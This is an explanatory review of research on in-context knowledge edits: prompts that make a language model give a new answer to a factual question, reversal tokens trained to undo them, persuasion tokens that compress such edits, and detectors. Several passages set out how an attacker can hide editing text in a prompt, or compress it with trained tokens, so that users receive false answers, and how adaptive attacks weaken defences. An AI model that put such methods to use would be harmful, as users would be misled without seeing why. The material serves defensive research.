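# Reversing in-context knowledge edits in language models

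## How a prompt overwrites a fact, and what undoing it can mean

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. When the model answers a factual question without help from its input, the answer comes from these weights. Some of these answers are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called knowledge editing. Many of these methods change a small part of the weights. An in-context knowledge edit leaves the weights unchanged and instead uses a passage in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, to make the model give a new answer to a factual question.

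Anyone who controls part of a prompt can make such an edit, and the person who reads the answer may never see it. This makes restoring the earlier answer a practical problem as well as a scientific one. Restoring it is easy if someone can remove the editing text, but much harder if the text has to stay.

### A fact as a triple

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. In the example used throughout this section, the subject is Danielle Darrieux, the French film actress, the relation is mother tongue, and the object is French. To check whether a model has the fact, a researcher gives it a query $p(s,r)$, which is text that names the subject and expresses the relation (here, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is"), and looks at how the model continues it. An edit aims to replace $o$ with another object $o'$, here English.

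Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, print a complete edit of this fact and define the general case. For a model $\mathcal{M}$, the original answer is the most probable continuation of the query alone:

$$o = \arg\max_x \; P_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid p(s,r))$$

The edited answer is the most probable continuation once an editing text $e$ stands in front of the query:

$$o' = \arg\max_x \; P_{\mathcal{M}}(x \mid e \oplus p(s,r))$$

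The upright bar means "given", and the symbol $\oplus$ joins two strings. The same $\mathcal{M}$ appears in both lines, and only its input differs.

After the edit, the prompt supports English, while the model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights alone) still supports French. This is a knowledge conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a standard division of such conflicts into three types: the prompt contradicts the weights, two passages in the prompt contradict each other, or the weights give different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. The Darrieux edit is the first type. A later sentence retracting the edit would add a conflict of the second type.

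Models tend to follow the prompt. Su and colleagues tested this with ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), they found that models are highly receptive to outside evidence, although they favour evidence that agrees with the knowledge in their weights. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, found that a model's reasoning is usually still coupled to its original knowledge, so swapping one fact in the prompt can damage answers that take several steps.

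### How an IKE prompt works

A single sentence in the prompt stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is English is already an in-context edit. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context knowledge editing, or IKE, for finer control. IKE uses in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue a pattern after a few worked examples of it. An IKE prompt opens with about 32 such examples, called demonstrations, followed by the new fact and then the question. Each demonstration consists of a statement labelled "New Fact", then a test prompt with its answer.

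In a copy demonstration, the test prompt repeats the wording of the new fact. One in the Darrieux prompt gives Dominique Zardi's mother tongue as Dutch, then repeats the same words with the same answer. An update demonstration changes the wording to illustrate that a new fact should hold under paraphrase. One gives Colette Darfeuil's mother tongue as Russian, and a differently phrased prompt about the language Darfeuil spoke also ends in Russian. In a retain demonstration, the test prompt is about a different subject. One gives Alain Marleix's mother tongue as Russian, but the test prompt is about Montesquieu, and the answer is still French. Zheng and colleagues mix copy, update and retain demonstrations in the ratio 1:3:4, so a full prompt has 4, 12 and 16 of them.

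A retrieval program picks these demonstrations from a pool of other edits. It turns each candidate into a vector, takes the nearest neighbours of the target edit and puts the closest match last. That is why the Darrieux prompt consists of claims about the mother tongues of other people, many of them French.

The pool comes from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced for testing edits. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true triple with a false object taken from another triple with the same relation. The false objects are ones the model initially rates as improbable, because earlier benchmarks often tested changes that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it is. A typical record also supplies two paraphrases of the query and ten neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other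 subjects that share the true object. For Darrieux, one neighbour is Montesquieu, whose native language should stay French after the edit. Because the demonstrations come from the same dataset, the Darrieux prompt also contains some thirty false statements about other subjects.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, removing one component at a time. The table's first two columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which the edited object is more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage of neighbourhood prompts on which the true object correctly remains more probable.

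| Prompt | Exact question | Paraphrases | Neighbours unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| Full IKE prompt | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy demonstrations | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

The new fact alone is enough to change the answer to the exact question almost every time. The demonstrations mainly control which other questions the edit affects. Without the retain examples, GPT-J gives the new answer to nearly all the neighbouring questions. Without the update examples, the edit depends too much on its original wording. Removing the copy examples makes little difference, but selecting the demonstrations at random lowered the neighbourhood score from 77.0 to 45.0.

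Newer models show the same pattern. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, found that with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), stating only the new fact succeeded on every exact question but left the true object ahead on only 49% of neighbourhood prompts. A full IKE prompt raised that to 84%.

### Deletion, reversal and clean-up

Suppose a model has processed the Darrieux prompt and answered "English", and someone wants it to answer "French" again. Undoing the edit could mean three things. Deletion takes the editing text out of the prompt. Reversal restores the original answer while the text stays in. Clean-up removes the edit along with everything people or models have since derived from it.

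Deleting the editing text always undoes the edit for a fresh run. Meng and colleagues define a language model of this type as a function $G$ from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, so with fixed weights, the same sequence gives the same distribution. An IKE edit does not change the weights, which Zheng and colleagues list among its advantages. Once the editing text is gone, the input is $p(s,r)$ again, and $G(p(s,r))$ is the same distribution as before the edit. If the software samples tokens from that distribution, individual answers may still vary, but French is exactly as likely as it was before the edit.

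"Fresh run" is a real condition here. A transformer, the standard design for these models, keeps a vector $h_i^{(l)}$ for each token position $i$ at each layer $l$, and Meng and colleagues write its update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}, \qquad a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The term $m_i^{(l)}$ works on one position at a time, but the attention term $a_i^{(l)}$ draws on every earlier position, so the editing text can affect the vectors of all the tokens after it. To go back to the original input, a program has to cut the editing text from the prompt and recompute the vectors from the remaining tokens, not reuse those saved from the earlier run.

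None of this helps with reversal, where the input is still $e \oplus p(s,r)$, perhaps with something extra between the two parts. The definition of $G$ does not tie its output on that sequence to its output on the bare query. Recovery is plausible because the unchanged weights still produce French when the query stands alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether an addition to the prompt or a change to the model's internal vectors can recover that answer. One such addition is a reversal token, which sits between the editing text and the question and should make the model ignore what came before.

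Deleting the editing text does not remove what the model has already written under its influence. Zheng and colleagues let GPT-J write freely after various edits. When one edit stated that a man named Pat Scully had German citizenship, the model wrote that he had received it as a boy in the 1950s, a detail that is not in the new fact. If an application copies such a sentence into a summary or a stored memory, it will still be there after the editing text is deleted. A leftover line saying that Darrieux grew up speaking English is itself a small in-context edit, so a later prompt that includes it is no longer the bare query to which the guarantee applies. The results for prompts containing only the new fact suggest how much that could matter.

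Reversal in this sense is unrelated to the "reversal curse", the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A" (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse*, 2023).

### Who would need reversal

Reversal is useful when a question passes through an application on its way to the model, because the user may be unable to see or change the whole prompt. Someone who can do both has little use for reversal, since deleting the editing text is simpler and certain to work. In the scenario that Youssef and colleagues describe, a user sends $p(s,r)$ through an API, and either the application or an attacker puts an editing text in front of it. The user asks for Darrieux's mother tongue, receives the answer "English", and sees no sign that any text came before the question.

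A user cannot delete text that she cannot see, but she controls her own question. Because the hidden text comes first, anything she puts at the start of her question falls between the editing text and the query, which is where a reversal token has to go. The company that runs the model may be able to inspect the full prompt, but it may still struggle to tell a malicious edit from a legitimate correction, because the two can have exactly the same form.

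Full IKE prompts are long, averaging 959 tokens on Qwen2.5-7B in the persuasion-token experiments. Youssef and colleagues trained special tokens to replace the demonstrations, which cut the average to 58. They warn that shorter editing prompts could make it easier to insert hostile text into a model's input, an attack known as prompt injection. The single-sentence results make this worry reasonable even without special tokens, at least for an attacker who does not care what happens to neighbouring facts.

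### The original answer and the true answer

Reversal restores whatever the model answered before the edit. In experiments on CounterFact, this looks like repair only because the dataset's edits insert falsehoods. For example, reversal replaces the false answer "English" with the model's original answer, "French."

Reversing an edit leaves the user worse off when the edit was a correct update. Zheng and colleagues use the example of Tom Brady, an American football player who played for the New England Patriots in 2019 and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020. A model trained on 2019 data gives the Patriots as his team. If someone adds the new team to the prompt in 2020, the model answers Buccaneers. A successful reversal works just as it did for Darrieux, but here it restores the outdated answer, the Patriots. Such cases are common, since *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information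 as a prevalent cause of conflicts between prompts and parametric knowledge.

Even within CounterFact, a model's original answer is not always true. In the persuasion-token experiments, with no editing text, GPT-J gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 17.1% of records, and Llama 3 did so in 7.5%. The true object was not the model's most probable answer in those records, so a perfect reversal would restore an error.

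The usual score for reversal leaves truth out altogether. Youssef and colleagues, in the reversal study, use matching accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's output for question $i$ with no edit, $\hat{y}_i$ is its output with both the editing text and the reversal method in place, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the two match and zero otherwise. Only the next token is compared, so two answers that start with the same token count as the same. Without reversal, outputs with and without the edit matched in 1.9% of cases for GPT2-XL, 2.2% for GPT-J and 0.6% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). A reversal method has to improve on these figures.

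The formula does not include the true object. If an unedited model had wrongly given Darrieux's mother tongue as Italian, a reversal would have to produce Italian, rather than the correct answer, French, to count as a success.

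## Training experiments with tokens that cancel an edit

In the reversal study, Youssef and colleagues trained tokens to go at the start of a user's question, which the user controls even when she cannot see the text before it. They used 2,000 CounterFact edits, each written as a full IKE prompt, half for training and half for testing. The models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 2019), GPT-J (6 billion, 2021) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion, 2024).

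### The training objective

Before its first layer, a language model replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, from a table with one row per vocabulary item. Youssef and colleagues added a row for a new token and trained only that row, a method called prompt tuning. They call the new token continuous because its vector does not have to match any word's embedding. Embeddings in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have 4,096 dimensions, so training one reversal token adjusts 4,096 numbers and leaves the model's original 8 billion fixed.

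A good reversal token $t$ has to do two things. When an edit is present, the model should answer as if neither the edit nor the token were there. When no edit is present, the token should change nothing, because a user who cannot see the full prompt would have to add it to every question. Three output distributions express this:

$$P_o = P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid p(s,r)), \qquad P_r = P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid e \oplus t \oplus p(s,r)), \qquad P_n = P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid t \oplus p(s,r))$$

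$P_o$ is the model's output on the bare query, $P_r$ is its output with the edit and the token, and $P_n$ is its output with the token but no edit. Both $P_r$ and $P_n$ should equal $P_o$.

Matching accuracy cannot guide the training directly. It registers only whether the top answer is the same, so a small change to the vector usually leaves the score where it was and gives no hint of which way to go. The loss instead compares whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

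$$KL[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they separate. Adding one divergence for each requirement gives the loss for continuous tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cont} = KL[P_r \,\|\, P_o] + KL[P_n \,\|\, P_o]$$

The term $KL[P_r \| P_o]$ trains the model to stop giving the edited answer. Suppose that, despite the token, the model still gives "English" a probability of 0.9 as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, while the bare query gives it 0.001. "English" alone then adds $0.9 \times \ln 900$, or about 6.1, to the loss. The sum weights each possible answer by its probability under $P_r$, so the largest penalties fall on answers that are likely with the edit and unlikely without it, which nearly always include the edited answer.

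The term $KL[P_n \| P_o]$ keeps the token from changing the model's answers to prompts that contain no edit. Because $KL[P_r \| P_o]$ involves only edited prompts, training without the first term could produce a vector that restores "French" after an IKE prompt but disrupts the answer when there is no edit.

The loss uses the model's own output on the bare query as its target. Like matching accuracy, it doesn't use the true object, so training requires no labeled correct answers.

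The token also cannot change the vectors already computed for the editing text, because that text comes before it and tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. It can change only what the model computes afterwards, including how much the query's tokens draw on the edit.

### What the continuous tokens restored

Youssef and colleagues trained for three epochs with each number of reversal tokens from one to ten, using five random seeds per setting. The table gives matching accuracy in percent. Averages for edited prompts cover all token counts and seeds.

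| Condition | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, no reversal token | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Edited prompt, continuous tokens, average | 66.7 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Edited prompt, continuous tokens, best run | 82.9 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Edited prompt, discrete tokens, average | 38.3 | 42.9 | 0.6 |
| Edited prompt, discrete tokens, best run | 78.6 | 73.1 | 0.9 |
| Unedited prompt, continuous tokens, average | 84.3 | 86.3 | 91.5 |
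| Unedited prompt, discrete tokens, average | 74.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 |

On the two larger models, one token, a single trained vector, restored an average of 79.5% of answers on GPT-J and 82.4% on Llama 3.1. Ten tokens raised these averages by only two or three points. The standard deviation between seeds was mostly around one point. These results are strong evidence that the original answer remains available to the model while a prompt of several hundred tokens contradicts it.

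Reversal was much less reliable on GPT2-XL. With one token, the average across seeds was 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, and it never reached 80% with any number of tokens. The study's reported figure of over 80% describes typical runs on GPT-J and Llama 3.1, but only the best runs on GPT2-XL. Youssef and colleagues suggest that edits may be easier to reverse in larger models because of their greater capacity, but the three models also differ in age and training data, so these results can't confirm that explanation.

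Some of the remaining failures probably come from the token rather than the edit. On Llama 3.1, the continuous tokens changed 8.5% of answers even when the prompt contained no edit. With an edit, 16.3% of answers failed to match the original ones. If the same questions tend to fail in both cases, the token alone causes about half of these failures. Matching accuracy cannot confirm this, because it counts the edited answer "English" and a new wrong answer such as "Italian" as the same failure.

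These side effects matter most to someone who adds the token to every question. Suppose a fraction $q$ of prompts contains a hidden edit. On Llama 3.1, the token raises the match rate on those prompts by about 83 points and lowers it on the others by 8.5 points. It restores more answers than it disturbs only if

$$83.1\,q > 8.5\,(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 9%. The same calculation gives about 15% for GPT-J and 20% for GPT2-XL. Few applications would have that many malicious edits. Youssef and colleagues propose running a detector first and adding the token only when it flags an edit, which would lower the cost to ordinary questions. Missed edits would then go unreversed, and false alarms would still expose some ordinary questions to the side effects.

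### The search for discrete tokens

Using a continuous token requires adding a new vector to the model's embedding table, which a user who can only send text cannot do. A discrete token is already in the vocabulary, so the user could put it directly in the question. Youssef and colleagues looked for such tokens in three steps, assuming that certain dimensions of an embedding control how the model treats earlier context.

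They began by finding those dimensions. Starting from the embedding $t_{init}$ of an existing token, they trained a vector $t_{tuned}$ to cancel edits while staying close to where it started:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = (1-\lambda)\,KL[P_r \,\|\, P_o] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cos}(t_{init}, t_{tuned})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{cos}$ is a cosine loss, which grows with the angle between two vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The dimensions that moved most despite this restraint are presumably the ones that matter for cancelling the edit. Each dimension gets a weight equal to its share of the total movement, along with an inverted weight:

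$$w = \frac{|t_{tuned} - t_{init}|}{\lVert t_{tuned} - t_{init} \rVert_1}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1/w}{\lVert 1/w \rVert_1}$$

If the three dimensions of a toy embedding account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the movement, $w$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and $\bar{w}$ is about (0.11, 0.22, 0.67). Youssef and colleagues ran this step with five seeds and continued with the seed that had the median accuracy.

They then trained a fresh vector $t$ on the full reversal loss plus a penalty for straying from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, which has $n$ items:

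$$\mathcal{L}_{disc} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{cont} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{cos}(t \odot \bar{w},\; \mathcal{V}_i \odot \bar{w})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The inverted weights let $t$ move fairly freely along the dimensions that cancel edits and hold it in place along the others.

Finally, they replaced the trained vector with a real token. They found the ten tokens in the vocabulary closest to $t$, now weighting the distance by $w$ so that the dimensions that cancel the edit counted most. They kept the token with the lowest reversal loss on a validation set.

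The penalty in the middle step averages over the entire vocabulary, so it pulls $t$ towards the vocabulary's average direction and not towards any particular token. A vector can therefore satisfy the penalty fairly well without being close to any token that has the same effect. This may be one reason why the final replacement so often lost the effect.

On Llama 3.1, the effect disappeared completely with discrete tokens, which averaged 0.6%, the same as no reversal. On GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the averages of 38.3% and 42.9% combine successful and failed runs. With one discrete token on GPT2-XL, the five seeds scored 3.8, 4.1, 3.5, 3.7 and 75.7%. The successful run found the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a text in a model's training data. The four failed runs found "UCLA", "NETWORK", "cellaneous" and "Henry".

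The longer sequences show the same split. Youssef and colleagues list the tokens for 20 runs on GPT2-XL, covering sequences of one, five, seven and ten tokens. The nine runs that include BOS score between 68.5 and 78.0%, and none of the other eleven exceeds 5.8%. On GPT-J, 14 of the 20 listed runs include BOS and score between 14.1 and 73.1%, while the six without it stay at 4.0% or below. BOS therefore seems necessary on GPT-J but not always sufficient, since the surrounding tokens can weaken its effect. The search seems to have found no useful token other than BOS.

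BOS presumably works because it signals the start of a new text. Youssef and colleagues also tried it on Llama 3.1, but it didn't improve the results. They suggest that a different training procedure may be the reason.

This pattern also affects how to read the ablations, which removed one part of the loss at a time. Without the KL terms, the averages fell to 2.0% on GPT2-XL, 2.6% on GPT-J and 0.7% on Llama 3.1, as expected when nothing in the training rewards reversal. Without the cosine term, GPT-J's average fell from 42.9% to 3.1%, but GPT2-XL's rose from 38.3% to 46.7%. That rise is small next to standard deviations of more than 30 points, and it could mean only that a few more runs happened to land on BOS.

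Discrete tokens also changed more answers to unedited prompts, between 24 and 30%. On Llama 3.1, the newest of the three models, they changed about a quarter of these answers and reversed almost no edits. Users can type discrete tokens themselves, but the tokens that work on Llama 3.1 can only be used with the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### The MQuAKE test

In an appendix, Youssef and colleagues tested continuous tokens on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require several facts in sequence. MQuAKE has no IKE demonstrations, so they used a list of questions with their edited answers. In one such list, the original broadcaster of *Grey's Anatomy* is the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), the BBC's director is Narendra Modi, Modi's country of citizenship is Australia, and Australia's capital is Oderzo. The list ends with the combined question and its answer, Oderzo.

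Without reversal tokens, at most 1% of answers matched the unedited output. With them, an average of 96.0% matched for GPT2-XL, 99.99% for GPT-J and 63.5% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 had the lowest average here, although it had the highest of the three on CounterFact. Youssef and colleagues attribute this lower score to the multi-step edits, which they think are harder for a larger model to resist.

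Youssef and colleagues do not say whether these scores come from the tokens trained on CounterFact or from new ones trained on MQuAKE. Success with the CounterFact tokens would show that a reversal token can cancel an unfamiliar kind of editing text, whereas success with new ones would show only that the training method works on a second dataset. Their statement that the tokens "generalize well" suggests reuse, but they report another full set of runs with one to ten tokens and five seeds, which fits either reading. The results therefore do not establish that the tokens transfer between editing formats.

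The near-perfect scores on the GPT models may also overstate how often the original facts were recovered, because only the first token of each output counts. An older model that wasn't trained as an assistant may well follow a bare question with a line break instead of an answer. If GPT-J did this on most MQuAKE questions, a reversal token could score almost 100% by restoring the line break, without recovering any fact. This is a conjecture, since Youssef and colleagues report only the scores, but it would explain why GPT-J did so much better on the apparently harder dataset.

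The example prompt also contains the final answer, "Oderzo". To reverse the edit, the model has to stop copying that answer, but it does not have to undo a chain of reasoning through four altered facts. The test therefore does not show whether a reversal token can undo a conclusion that the model itself has inferred from edited premises.

### A less favourable retest

First-token scoring also limits the main experiment. A model that begins with "French" might mention English in the next sentence, and matching accuracy would still count the answer as a success. Users of current systems usually receive whole paragraphs, often after a long stretch of reasoning in which the model can refer back to the editing text many times. Youssef and colleagues did not test outputs this long or models with more than 8 billion parameters.

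They also trained and tested on prompts of the same form, with about thirty demonstrations in a fixed layout, because IKE needs demonstrations that share the edited fact's relation, and few datasets make those easy to find. A token trained this way might cancel text that looks like an IKE prompt but have much less effect on a false sentence in a news article or an email.

Another group, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), retested the prompt-based reversal technique in *EditRisk-Bench*, which uses 6,863 test items to measure the harm an attacker could do with knowledge edits, from false facts to biased statements and unsafe advice. They tested edits to the weights as well as edits in the prompt. For in-context edits, they found that the technique led to partial recovery, especially on larger models, but described it as unstable and sensitive to the prompting strategy.

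That finding agrees with the original results for GPT2-XL and for discrete tokens. It fits less well with the results for continuous tokens on GPT-J and Llama 3.1, where five seeds gave almost the same score. The cause of the difference is unclear because Mao and colleagues describe their reversal method in one sentence and do not explain how they trained the tokens. Their preliminary analysis is too limited to overturn the original scores, but it is a reason to doubt that reversal at 80% or more will carry over to a new set-up without careful retraining.

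The benchmark's other results show that, to be useful, reversal would have to work on more capable models and on questions that combine several facts. In tests on individual facts, IKE edits succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 91% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 56% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the more capable models were, if anything, more susceptible. When a question combined several facts, IKE produced the attacker's intended conclusion only 29% of the time on GPT-4, but PokeMQA, an in-context method designed for such questions, did so 69% of the time. Nobody has trained reversal tokens against edits of that kind.

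Outside users of proprietary models such as GPT-4 normally cannot train or use continuous tokens, because training one requires gradients through the whole network and using one requires inserting its vector into the model's input. The company that runs the model can do both, so it could train the tokens and offer them to customers if it were willing to let users override text supplied by applications built on its model.

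### Persuasion tokens

The method behind reversal tokens works equally well in the opposite direction. In the persuasion-token study, Youssef and colleagues trained vectors that make a short edit behave like a full IKE prompt. The new fact stands between opening tokens and closing tokens, and training adjusts only their embeddings. If $P_{PT}$ is the model's output after this short prompt and $P_{IKE}$ its output after the full one, the basic loss is

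$$\mathcal{L} = KL[P_{PT} \,\|\, P_{IKE}]$$

Reversal tokens and persuasion tokens differ only in their target. A reversal token moves the output of an edited prompt towards that of the bare query, while persuasion tokens move the output of a one-sentence edit towards that of a prompt with 32 demonstrations.

Youssef and colleagues add further pairs of prompts to the training. The model should give the same output for a paraphrased question as it would after a full IKE prompt, and the same output for a question about a neighbouring subject as it would with no edit. Empty edits, which have the special tokens but no fact between them, should also have no effect. This last condition serves the same purpose as $KL[P_n \| P_o]$ in the reversal loss. Other training prompts have five or ten unrelated edits between the target edit and the question, so that the edit still works when it is far from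 the question.

The experiments used one, three, five, seven or ten tokens on each side of the fact, with 800 CounterFact edits for training and another 1,000 for testing. With the best number of tokens for each model, the edited object was more probable than the true one on at least 99.8% of exact questions and 97.9% of paraphrases. Full IKE prompts do about as well on both, but the tokens affect other facts less. The share of neighbouring questions on which the true object stayed more probable rose from 76.5% under IKE to 81.3% with the tokens on GPT-J, from 73.8 to 84.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 81.7 to 85.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 84.4 to 88.6% on Llama 3.

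A second dataset, zsRE, contains questions and answers but no IKE demonstrations, so the baseline is a prompt with only the new fact. Persuasion tokens raised accuracy on paraphrased questions from 88.0% to 97.5% on GPT-J and from 95.1% to 98.9% on Llama 3.

The shorter prompts (58 tokens on average, instead of 959) cut the time per edit on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training the tokens took about 15.5 hours, so the time saved equals the training time after roughly 398,000 queries. A large application could reach that number quickly. An attacker who obtained tokens trained by someone else could skip the training.

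Youssef and colleagues also measured how well an edit works when 10, 50 or 100 other edits come between it and the question. In their summary, they report that edits remain strong at every distance and that the main harm is to neighbouring facts. On Llama 3, the neighbour score fell from about 90% to 75% with 100 intervening edits. Training with distractors helped. Llama 3 tokens trained without them still succeeded on 91.9% of exact questions after 100 intervening edits, but their success on paraphrases fell from 99.4% with no intervening edits to 80.3% with 100.

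For GPT-J, however, the summary is misleading. It takes the best value of each score separately, so the edit success of one configuration appears beside the neighbour score of another. The detailed results, given here as the percentage of exact questions on which the edited object is more probable, look very different:

| Tokens on each side | No other edits | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
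| 1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 60.3 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 20.2 | 19.4 |

Unedited GPT-J prefers the false object in 17.1% of cases. With three or more tokens on each side, a hundred later edits about other subjects brought the model almost back to this rate, although the original edit was still in the prompt. This was in effect an untrained reversal of the edit. Youssef and colleagues do not discuss it, and the cause might be a general breakdown on long prompts rather than anything specific to the edit. The other three models do not show this effect, so it would be a poor basis for a defence.

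### Whether reversal tokens can cancel persuasion tokens

Suppose an attacker encloses "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" in persuasion tokens, and the user begins her question with a reversal token. The two sets of vectors would have opposite effects on the same frozen model, and no published experiment appears to have tested which effect would be stronger. In the persuasion-token study, Youssef and colleagues cite reversal tokens as existing work on the risk of prompt injection but do not test them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites both kinds of token but studies only edits to the weights.

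Existing results do not clearly favour persuasion tokens or reversal tokens. Persuasion tokens trained with distractors can preserve an edit across a good deal of later text, but that text never included a vector optimised to cancel them. Reversal tokens have mostly been tested on IKE prompts, which look nothing like one sentence between special tokens. Whichever tokens were trained last, with access to the other kind, would probably have the advantage. Both studies used GPT-J and CounterFact, so the experiment would not be hard to run.

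Research on prompt injection gives some indication of what happens when an attacker can adapt to a defence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is supposed to process, such as a web page. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five continuous tokens that make a frozen model ignore such instructions. On a benchmark of 31,000 hand-designed attacks, the average success rate across four models fell to 0.24%, about as low as with defences that retrain the weights. For attacks optimised with knowledge of the tokens, the average success rate fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Youssef and colleagues ran no comparable test of reversal tokens, so the 80% figure applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence.

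DefensiveTokens would probably not cancel a knowledge edit themselves. They are trained to separate instructions from data, and a false statement about Darrieux is data. Unlike reversal tokens, they also come at the very start of the input, where they can influence everything that follows. When Chen and colleagues moved five of them to the end of the input on Llama 3.1, the attack success rate dropped to zero, but the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 28.5% to 5.1%. A token that blocks unwanted text may also ruin the answer, which is another reason to test reversal tokens on more than the next token.

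The same study is relevant to the failure of discrete reversal tokens. On Llama 3.1, the trained embeddings were more than a hundred times larger than those of ordinary vocabulary items (the absolute values of their entries summed to 4,332 on average, against 34). Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no existing token could have the same effect. The comparison overstates the case, because they started from random vectors that would already measure about 3,300 on this scale, so most of the size was there before training. Still, their instructions in ordinary words protected the models much less well than trained vectors did, which is consistent with the gap between discrete and continuous reversal tokens.

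### The cost to legitimate corrections

A reversal token is trained to restore $P_o$ whatever the editing text contains, and it has no information about whether that text is true. A token that worked perfectly would therefore cancel a true update, such as Tom Brady's move to Tampa Bay, just as it would cancel a false one.

Youssef and colleagues measured the token's side effects only on queries with no text before them, so their results don't show whether the token makes the model ignore other context. In a real application, that context may include the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation or a document the user is asking about. Ignoring any of these could be worse than leaving the edit in place, and nobody has measured how often it would happen.

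A more selective token would need some signal about where each passage came from. *LTBD* (2026) takes a step toward this for prompt injection by training delimiters that mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, again with the model frozen. Such delimiters might let a model keep a correction from the operator and disregard one from a web page. But whoever adds them would have to see the whole prompt and know the source of each part, and the user in the reversal scenario can do neither.

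## Measurements of outputs, layers and attention in edited models

For the same study, Youssef and colleagues built a detector that an application could run before adding a reversal token. They also measured what an edit and a BOS token do inside GPT2-XL. Because they only observed the model as it ran, these measurements can show what accompanies an edit but are weaker evidence of what makes it work.

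### Detecting an edit from ten probabilities

The detector needs only the ten highest next-token probabilities, which some interfaces return along with the answer. The same four researchers had found in earlier work that edits to the weights make a model more certain of its output, and they expected edits in the prompt to do the same.

They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

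$$P(\text{edited}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(b + w_1 p_1 + \cdots + w_{10}\, p_{10})\right)}$$

Here $p_1, \ldots, p_{10}$ are the ten probabilities, and training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularization) pushes the unhelpful ones to zero. The classifier receives the probabilities without their tokens, so it can distinguish a model that puts almost all its probability on one token from a model that spreads it over several, but not "English" from "French".

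The data were the 2,000 edited prompts from the reversal experiments and the same 2,000 questions with nothing in front of them, again split evenly between training and testing. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain an edit, recall is the share of edited prompts that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column is the share of unedited prompts flagged by mistake, which can be calculated from precision and recall because the test set has 1,000 prompts of each kind.

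| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 21.3 |

These are good scores for a classifier with so little information, but on Llama 3.1 it also flagged about one in five questions that had no edit.

### What the detector may be responding to

The two kinds of prompt in this test differ greatly in length as well as in whether they contain an edit. In a sample of 100 examples for GPT2-XL, prompts averaged 877.3 tokens with an edit and 8.13 without. Token count alone would separate the two kinds almost perfectly in such a test set. The logistic regression does not receive the length, but the probabilities may reflect it indirectly, because a long prompt full of examples narrows down what can come next.

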